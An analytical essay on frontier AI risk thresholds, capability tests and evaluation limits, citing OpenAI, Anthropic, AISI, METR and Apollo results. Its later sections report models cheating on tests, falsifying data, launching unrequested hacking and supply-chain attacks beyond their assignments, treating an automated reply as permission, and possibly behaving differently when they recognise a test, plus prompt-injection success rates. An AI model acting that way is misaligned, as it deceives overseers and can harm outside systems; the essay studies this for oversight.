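How much risk a model appears to add depends on the baseline. Suppose the chance of a crippling attack on a power grid is 1% a year without AI, each new model adds 0.2 percentage points, and the limit for each model is 0.25 points. Every developer that compares its model with the world just before its release will find that the model is within the limit, but after ten releases the chance of an attack has tripled to 3% a year. The problem gets worse if companies include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, since each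 can then justify being reckless by predicting that the others will be.

A fixed baseline, such as the risk with no frontier AI at all, would prevent this drift. But it would be harsh on a latecomer whose model adds nothing to what criminals can already use. A regulator could set one limit on the risk each model adds and another on the total risk.

The risk threshold should also depend on benefits, because people accept more risk from an activity that does them more good. Koessler and colleagues would consider benefits when setting the threshold. If a company could instead cite benefits each time it exceeded the threshold, the threshold would have little force. Maritime regulators have tried to compare risks and benefits systematically. They used airline revenue to estimate how much benefit outweighs the risk of one death, then applied the same ratio to ships. This method works poorly for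 AI because a scientific discovery may be worth far more than the developer earns from it.

Estimates of AI's total benefit can also mislead. According to SCL, the House of Commons business committee used OECD estimates to calculate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. But much of that gain might come from models that pose little risk. A company deciding whether to release a dangerous model needs to know how much people would lose if it waited six months and added better safeguards, which is probably much less.

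### Who should decide

The survey's experts thought that general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies, including governments and regulators, were most responsible for dealing with AI risks, and that users and the public were most vulnerable to them. A developer that sets its own risk limit is therefore choosing a risk that falls mostly on other people, while it keeps much of the revenue. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to set the limit, and that companies should do it only until regulators do. OpenAI has also argued that democratically accountable standards would be better than laboratories largely deciding their own rules, according to TechRadar's report on British lawmakers' calls for AI regulation.

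Experts are needed to estimate the risk, but they can't determine from their expertise how much of it other people should bear. They also disagree about what matters. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts for their top three concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth for severity.

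The House of Commons business committee would have ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide how much risk is acceptable. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* would leave technical details, including thresholds, out of the law itself so that officials can update them. These positions are compatible if "threshold" means a test score. Ministers could decide that the public should bear at most a one-in-a-million chance of a mass-casualty attack each year, and specialists could work out which test results correspond to that limit. If specialists also set the limit, they would be making a political decision that the committee would give to ministers.

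Ministers have their own biases. They want growth before the next election, and a disaster may come after they have left office. Many of the people at risk from a model live in other countries and can't vote for them. Public involvement can counter some of this. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a public consultation on which uses of AI to prohibit, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, and a government could also consult the public on levels of risk. When the NRC prepared its original safety goals for nuclear power plants, it held two public workshops in 1981 and four public meetings in 1982, then spent two years evaluating the goals and consulted its expert advisers (*Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants*, 2000).

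That took about five years, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time. A government could start with a provisional limit and a date for reviewing it. In Britain, Burnham has announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. His four proposed safeguards include independent assessment of how well companies manage risk, but none of the four specifies how much risk may remain after a company has taken precautions.

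## Turning acceptable risk into capability thresholds

Even if a government set a limit on acceptable risk, someone would still have to convert it into a level of AI ability that tests can detect, such as completing a practice cyberattack without help. Companies have mostly chosen these levels without publishing a calculation that links them to a risk limit.

### Why developers measure ability

Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the industry's reasons for basing thresholds on capability. Capability is a compromise between training compute and estimated risk because it is more closely related to harm than compute is, and easier to measure than the probability of an attack.

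The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a threshold based on ability alone can miss how people will use a system. Suppose two companies have equally capable hacking models. One gives access to 40 hospital security teams it has vetted, and the other posts the weights online. The second company creates far more risk. Risk can also fall while ability stays the same, for example if software makers fix most of the flaws a model can find.

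Vague wording is another problem. OpenAI's first framework set a threshold of "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and Pistillo (2025) points out in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that observers could reasonably disagree about what that means. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more precise. It compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021 and defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, but it still requires the help to be "meaningful".

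Pistillo wants standards bodies to draw up a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that make up a dangerous one, so that every company tests for the same things. He also cites British government guidance that observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### Different lines for the same attack

The companies differ widely on cybersecurity. The table paraphrases OpenAI's 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 and Anthropic's policy of July 2026.

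| Company | Level | What a model must do to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of practical flaws |
| OpenAI | Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general goal |
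| Google DeepMind | One level | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | None | No cyber threshold |

In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic described the danger from cyberattacks but called the right threshold unclear. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a July preprint from a supervised research programme, explains that Anthropic dropped the category in version 3.0.

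OpenAI's levels depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's level depends on how much harm the model would add compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI would rate a model High as soon as tests showed that it could automate attacks on ordinary companies. The same model might add too little harm to reach Google DeepMind's level if few criminals could get access to it.

Two models released in April 2026 show the difference. Both were tested on TLO, a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a trusted access programme. Although Mythos Preview completed the attack more often, Anthropic's policy didn't require any precautions against this danger, though the company could still choose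 to take them.

### Calculating the harm from a cyberattack

Anterola and colleagues try to put such thresholds on a common scale by estimating expected harm, the average harm per year. For each type of attack, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack

They do this once without AI and once with the model available. The difference is the harm that AI adds, which they sum over ten types of attack and multiply by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. That number is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and 2 for open weights, because the developer can't control the copies.

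One of the ten types is ransomware or a network takeover at a large company. These are the inputs for a model with Mythos Preview's abilities:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year without AI | 50,000 | Assumption |
| Chance of success without AI | 50% | Assumption |
| Harm per successful attack | $4 million | Assumption |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 5,000 (10% more) | Assumption |
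| Chance of success for the extra attempts | 60% | Mythos Preview's TLO result, which they assume carries over to real companies |
| Release multiplier for public access | 1 | Reference point, by definition |

Without AI, these attacks cause 50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million, or $100 billion of harm a year. The model adds 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. Releasing the weights would double that to $24 billion. If only vetted customers had access, the assumed multiplier for this type of attacker would be 0.009, and the added harm would fall from $12 billion to $108 million.

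The first three inputs are less independent than they look, because Anterola and colleagues chose values for the ten types of attack to match an outside estimate of the world's total yearly losses from cybercrime. That estimate is $500 billion, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the ends of that range, the $12 billion becomes $2.4 billion or $24 billion.

The 60% success rate is also doubtful. The paper gets 8.4% when it instead multiplies estimated chances of success at each stage of a ransomware attack, and it leaves the sevenfold gap as an open question. At 8.4%, the model would add $1.7 billion. But the calculation assumes that AI doesn't help with the 50,000 attacks that would have happened anyway. If those also succeeded 60% of the time, the model would add $32 billion. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders, although a company could use the same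 model to find and fix its own flaws.

With public access, the total for all ten types of attack is $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, which they take from California's definition of a catastrophe. Even at the low end of the baseline range, the total with public access is $13.6 billion. With access for vetted customers, the total is $0.32 billion, but it is below $1 billion only because of release multipliers for which the paper cites no source.

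They suggest treating the multiplier as a target. To stay under $1 billion, a company would have to show an auditor that its identity checks, monitoring and other safeguards cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. The exact percentage is uncertain, but it gives the auditor something to check.

The $1 billion limit itself is less useful. In California's law it refers to damage from one incident, whereas the risk model estimates a yearly total, 73% of which comes from phishing, other common scams and relatively simple attacks. By the same calculation, an AI model that failed every TLO run would still add $49.9 billion a year. Both AI models exceed the limit by so much that it can't distinguish one that can take over a corporate network from one that mostly helps with scam emails.

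Anterola and colleagues therefore based their minimum threshold on whether a model can complete the whole TLO attack at least some of the time with a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The budget has to be fixed because models do better with more tokens. No model managed a complete attack before 2026, so they regard the first success as a qualitative change. They say the threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed. The threshold may be sensible, but they derived it from a judgement about ability rather than from a level of acceptable risk.

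Their rule for small samples also has a flaw. To stop one lucky run from deciding the result, they require the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero. But any success puts it above zero. One success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.3%, so one lucky run would still be enough. Requiring a lower end of at least 5% would prevent that, but GPT-5.5, with two successes in ten, would then fall below the threshold.

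### Why biology yields no number

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have fairly similar lower thresholds for biological weapons. OpenAI's, called High, covers novices creating known threats. Anthropic's, called CB-1, covers people with basic technical backgrounds making or obtaining weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Google DeepMind's covers attackers with low to medium resources.

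The upper thresholds are harder to compare. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole production process without human help. Anthropic's CB-2 covers models that could help capable groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Google DeepMind has no equivalent threshold.

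The expected-harm formula works poorly for sophisticated biological attacks because there is no data for any of its three terms. Attempts are so rare that the number per year is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three terms, but they have no record of past attacks with which to correct their estimates. For cybercrime, they can use breach reports.

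TLO also has no biological counterpart. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and the attacker has to succeed at every one. AI has helped most with information. The best models score about 52% on a test of virology skills, compared with an average of about 22% for experts. Measured help is much weaker for the whole process, which also requires materials and practical skill.

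Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 2 chance of getting the planning right and a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing everything after that. An AI that made the planning perfect would double the chance of a successful attack, but only from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. The increase stays this small only while the later stages stay difficult, and laboratory automation and biological design tools may be making them easier. An attacker may also have more than one way to complete a stage. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%.

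Anterola and colleagues would like a threshold that might trigger when AI doubles an attacker's chance of success, with the help concentrated in the difficult stages. They can't apply it yet because nobody has produced the necessary estimates for those stages. The nearest evidence is from Anthropic's own trials, in which Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's scores on written laboratory protocols by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of two that Anthropic had set beforehand. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so these differences may be noise.

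*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices working in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. The main outcome was completing a linked series of laboratory tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did. The groups were about equal in size, so these percentages represent roughly four people and five people.

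The trial produced no evidence that those models helped novices finish, but it was too small to rule out a large effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded and five in the other, the gap could easily have been due to chance. The trial could therefore have missed a doubling, the effect size Anthropic had chosen as its warning sign.

The trial also can't show how much later models help novices. On the virology test, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from about 41% in August 2025 to about 52% in April 2026. The increase is a reason not to rely on the trial's result for newer models, though it doesn't prove that they help more in a laboratory. Because the trial tested only novices, it doesn't show how much a model helps an expert team, which is the concern behind CB-2.

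### Measuring the speed of AI research

Automated AI research could speed up AI development until people can't keep up, which would make every other risk harder to manage. Because it isn't a type of attack, nobody can count the attempts or quantify the harm from each, so company thresholds refer to the rate of progress.

OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. An April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy referred to progress at twice the expected rate, with AI as a plausible cause. Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

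The first two are similar because each produces one more year of progress than usual. A company that works at double speed for a year makes two years of progress, and one that works at five times the normal speed for three months makes 15 months of progress. Anterola and colleagues propose the second version as a common minimum, requiring progress at five times the trend or faster for at least three months.

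They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and apply the rule to Mythos Preview. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, while Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is a gain of about 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the earlier trend of about 16.4, which is below the threshold. The earlier trend has to come from a fixed period, because otherwise steady acceleration would keep raising the baseline.

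This minimum is so high that a company could improve its models at four times the trend for a year, gaining three extra years of progress, without crossing it. The rule also measures past progress, and most of the work behind Mythos Preview's score was done before the model existed to help. Anthropic's April wording avoided this problem by covering progress the company expects as well as progress it observes. Its November conclusion that it had met its research threshold also relied on expectations.

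The index also doesn't show why progress sped up. A company might have bought more chips, for example. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may call for stronger safeguards whatever the cause.

### What companies did when models reached a threshold

In April 2025, OpenAI said that if a model reached its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, the company would halt further development until it had specified the safeguards and security controls such a model requires. It expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached that threshold. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised OpenAI for not having worked out its response to Critical capabilities yet.

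On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. The company stopped work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new controls and let other work continue.

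Eleven days later, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place.

OpenAI found on September 1 that Astra had met the Critical threshold. The model had discovered previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into a working attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. At the same time, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and it released the model on September 3, according to its *Safety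 overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI had defined Critical in advance, and the wording it applied in September was essentially unchanged from April 2025. It reported the result even though this delayed a major product. It had also set a general requirement to protect Critical models during development, but it worked out many of the specific protections in the weeks when it already suspected that Astra was Critical.

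Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development depends on when the promise took effect. It paused some of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that it never had to halt, because it had the new controls in place by the time it formally classed the model as Critical. But on that reading, a company can avoid a halt by finishing its safeguards before it finishes its assessment. The rule would be firmer if it applied as soon as the company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

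OpenAI also left open how good the safeguards had to be. Under its framework, staff should set a required level of effectiveness for each one. In September OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for an earlier model. Other safeguards may catch many of the requests it didn't refuse. But the announcement gave no pass mark, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a refusal rate of 85% would have stopped the release.

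The framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI would have to judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

In May 2025, as a precaution, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its CB-1 biology threshold. It kept that status for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, and found that neither had crossed the CB-2 threshold. The response to CB-1 is fairly settled, since Anthropic already runs filters and access controls for models at that level.

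The finding on CB-2 depends on how one reads the threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged that if the threshold is read "at face value", Opus 4.7 and "many models already" give significant help to people working on novel weapons. Anthropic considered that reading too literal for the risk it had in mind and said it would probably revise the wording.

Anthropic may be right, because helping with one step of a project doesn't necessarily make a catastrophe much more likely. But the April policy named no test results that would count as crossing the threshold. It called for a compelling argument that the likelihood of catastrophe had not risen significantly. When a company reinterprets its threshold after models seem to have met it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or making an excuse. Anthropic could avoid that doubt by publishing,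 before it tests a model, which results would count as crossing CB-2 and what it would then do.

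## What evaluations can and cannot show

A company that publishes its pass marks in advance still needs a test that measures the right thing. Evaluators choose a task, give the model the tools and support it needs to show its full ability, run the trials, score them, and infer what the model would do in real use. A mistake at any step can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### From the task to the conclusion

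AISI's hardest hacking test illustrates each step. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

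**Choosing the task.** Evaluators can't ask a model to attack a real company or make a real pathogen, so they use a stand-in. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three kinds. The first takes the least work. It compares a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe, so it is only as good as that earlier judgement. The second tests for a skill that attackers lack, and works if experts have correctly identified what holds attackers back. The third simulates a long stretch of an attack, as Zero Energy does, and needs fewer assumptions but more work. The choice of subject matters too. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, warns that a model's performance varies greatly across areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of how the model would do in others.

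Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Evaluators improve the prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, remove its safeguards, or add scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a problem in steps. With too little elicitation, a test measures the evaluators' effort more than the model's ability. Elicitation can also inflate a score if evaluators tune their methods on the test tasks, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and testing.

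Results also depend on how much time and computing power each run is allowed. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. In other tests, AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changed both how capable agents appeared and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

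A mistake in Zero Energy's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which gave them an advantage AISI hadn't intended. Evaluations can also harm outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do. The conditions that make a test informative can also make it dangerous. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access.

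Zero Energy was easy to score because the model either recovered a particular administrator's password record or didn't. Written answers are harder to score. AISI often has another AI model grade them against an expert's marking guide, and checks that model's grades against those of human experts. A low score may mean that the tested model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the model refused to answer or deliberately underperformed.

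An attack on a real company could be harder than the one AISI simulated. Zero Energy, the simulated company, had no security staff to notice the intruder, and AISI had to switch off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. But AISI thinks that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results, so it describes them as a minimum. That minimum applies to networks like this one and isn't a success rate against real companies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre interpreted the results in much the same way. It said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but still told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

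A success is stronger evidence than a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which shows that it can do the task under these conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only that it didn't succeed with the tools and budget AISI gave it.

### What a clean result proves

Safety tests often look for rare behavior, such as a model helping to make a weapon. The best possible result is that the behavior never occurs during the test, which is more reassuring when there are more trials.

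Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a model's failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 such trials the bound is about 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of passing all 300. This bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which might be zero, though 300 trials can't show that.

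| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The testing in the last row is too expensive for long tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price three million runs would cost about $504 million. Testing with single questions is far cheaper but reveals little about what an agent does over 15 hours.

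OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, describes a failure that a small test would probably miss. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, put Astra through a simulated research task 10,000 times. Astra falsified data in 17 runs, or 0.17%. A test of 300 runs would have had about a 60% chance of finding no falsified data.

The 3/n calculation also assumes that the trials represent real use. Apollo ran the same task another 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. This gives an upper bound of 0.015%, but only for prompts with the explanation. Without it, the rate was about 11 times that bound. Small changes in wording like this one can matter a lot, and a developer can't test every change that a million users will come up with.

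Trials must also be independent. Three hundred rewordings of the same question may provide little more evidence than a handful of different questions. And the scorer has to detect every failure, since a result of zero failures can mean that the scorer missed some.

These assumptions fail most badly for deliberate attackers, who keep trying where an ordinary user would ask once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better because they learn from their failures and can reuse and share any request that works. The average failure rate over a fixed set of prompts is therefore a poor guide to whether an attacker will succeed.

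Evaluations can measure how often an attacker succeeds within a set number of tries. OpenAI and the security firm Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions in material that Astra reads could hijack it. The estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This measure is more informative than a one-attempt rate, but it still depends on the attackers' skill.

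### How scoring and set-up change the result

A larger sample doesn't help if evaluators can't agree on what counts as success. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines a 50% time horizon as how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

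| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which measures how much work the model does within the rules. This may understate ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting cheating as success probably overstates ability, since finding an answer is different from working it out. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

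METR considered none of the three figures robust. Based on other test scores and the long-term trend, it still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The problem extends beyond one model or laboratory, since AISI reported in July that it found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets any company's model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. Its best score was 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for Astra to preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.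 With this second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none.

Both scores are genuine, but many people misused them by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. A safety assessor would usually need Astra's higher score, though, because customers and attackers can use the features a company builds for its model, and a test without them may miss a dangerous ability. ARC-AGI-3 isn't a safety test, but if a capability threshold were set at 80% on a similar test, the choice of harness would determine whether the model crossed it.

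A test's set-up can reverse the ranking of two models. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target outside the assignment. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

AISI found the opposite order in the simulated trials described earlier. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, Astra completed unrequested supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. An older model, GPT-5.5, never completed one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The models again faced a hard hacking task, but in these trials earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The attacks reached no real systems because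 other AI models generated the network's responses.

The instructions made a large difference. In the pre-release results OpenAI published from AISI's simulation, Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% and 29.2% figures come from separate accounts of AISI's work, and a different mix of scenarios or definition of an attack could explain the gap. Astra also often asked for permission and sometimes treated the automated reply, which told it to use its judgement, as approval. The two older models never asked for permission.

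OpenAI's test and AISI's test both concern whether a model stays within its assignment. Astra did so in OpenAI's test but not in AISI's, which used a different kind of temptation, so neither result invalidates the other. OpenAI acknowledges that a rate of zero on its test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. A broad claim that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope therefore needs more evidence than a test with one kind of temptation.

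### When a model recognises the test

A model may also notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo found that, at a high reasoning setting, Astra expressed this awareness in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 50.6% at its maximum setting. Because of this awareness, and because testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour wasn't substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

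Awareness of being tested can bias a result in either direction. A model might behave better because it expects to be graded, or more recklessly because it thinks nothing around it is real. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. But a model can also be wrong about this. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies stated that parts of a real environment were simulated before acting outside their assignments.

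One remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final turn with simulated tools. Astra's actions received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, far less than in Apollo's scenarios but more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%. In tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it less likely that awareness explains the improvement.

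All these figures count only what a model writes in its reasoning, and a model might recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. If models express awareness of being tested less often, the tests could therefore be better or the reasoning less informative. METR has a similar worry about misbehaviour itself. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI detected and reported such conduct. It said a much cleaner record from a future model could be more concerning if that model had learned to avoid detection.

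The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the mismatch between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in use. Its causes include evaluation awareness and unrepresentative tasks. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, quote the review's conclusion that reliable safety testing before deployment "has become harder to conduct".

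### Letting others check the result

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, to require evidence that others can check. They describe an "evidential inversion", in which the most consequential claims are often the hardest to verify. A paper on image recognition usually comes with code and a fixed test set, whereas a statement that outside experts found a model gave no dangerous help with weapons usually omits the test procedure and the reason for the threshold. In a 2025 index they cite, AI developers averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency, and no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

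The proposed rules would apply when researchers use results to argue that a model is safe enough, below a threshold or ready for release, but not when they only report a test score. Researchers would list each safety claim and choose one of three levels of disclosure, and reviewers could challenge that choice.

| Level | What authors share | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, enough for anyone to rerun the test | A full empirical conclusion |
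| Controlled | The sensitive material with confidential reviewers, and a summary with the public | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | The claim and the reasons why not even confidential reviewers can see the evidence | Background only, never a claim that a model is below a threshold |

Authors would also state which version of the model they tested, in what environment, with which safeguards and tools, and what remained uncertain. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical paper claiming that a model stays below a weapons threshold on 2,400 prompts. In the scope statement, the testers disclose that they gave the model no agent scaffolding, didn't estimate the grader's error rate and didn't control for evaluation awareness. Readers would then see how much narrower the evidence is than the headline claim.

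Publishing a weapons test could help someone make a weapon. The controlled level mostly avoids this risk by letting a few vetted reviewers see the material without making it public. Critics could also object that such reviewers are few and often have ties to the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude reviewers employed by companies, limit terms to three years, and bar anyone who had worked with the authors in the past five years.

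The objection that companies would publish elsewhere is harder to answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, but OpenAI released Astra with a system card that no conference had reviewed. The confidential review pilot that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would also cover at most five papers a year. The three levels would have more effect in a legal standard that applied to system cards, because a company couldn't avoid them by publishing elsewhere.

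Reproducibility also can't fix a bad test. Outsiders who reran Zero Energy might have found the router error, and outsiders with METR's data could rescore the cheating. But if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a second team that runs the same test will probably get the same misleading result.

### What a standard must fix about tests

A standard can stop developers from choosing test conditions after seeing the results, even though it can't prescribe one test for every danger. For elicitation, it should set a minimum budget and require the tools that a realistic attacker or customer would have, including the developer's own features. It could also require evaluators to keep increasing the budget until results stop improving, which takes time. AISI's 2024 plan allowed one to two weeks for quick automated tests, including checks and reporting, and several weeks for the most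 thorough expert testing. A three-day window like Apollo's would be too short for most of that work.

The sample size should depend on the failure rate the standard allows. If the limit is one in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 representative trials without a failure, and more if any fail. If the limit is one in a million and each trial takes hours, testing alone can't show that a model meets it, and the developer will need other evidence of safety.

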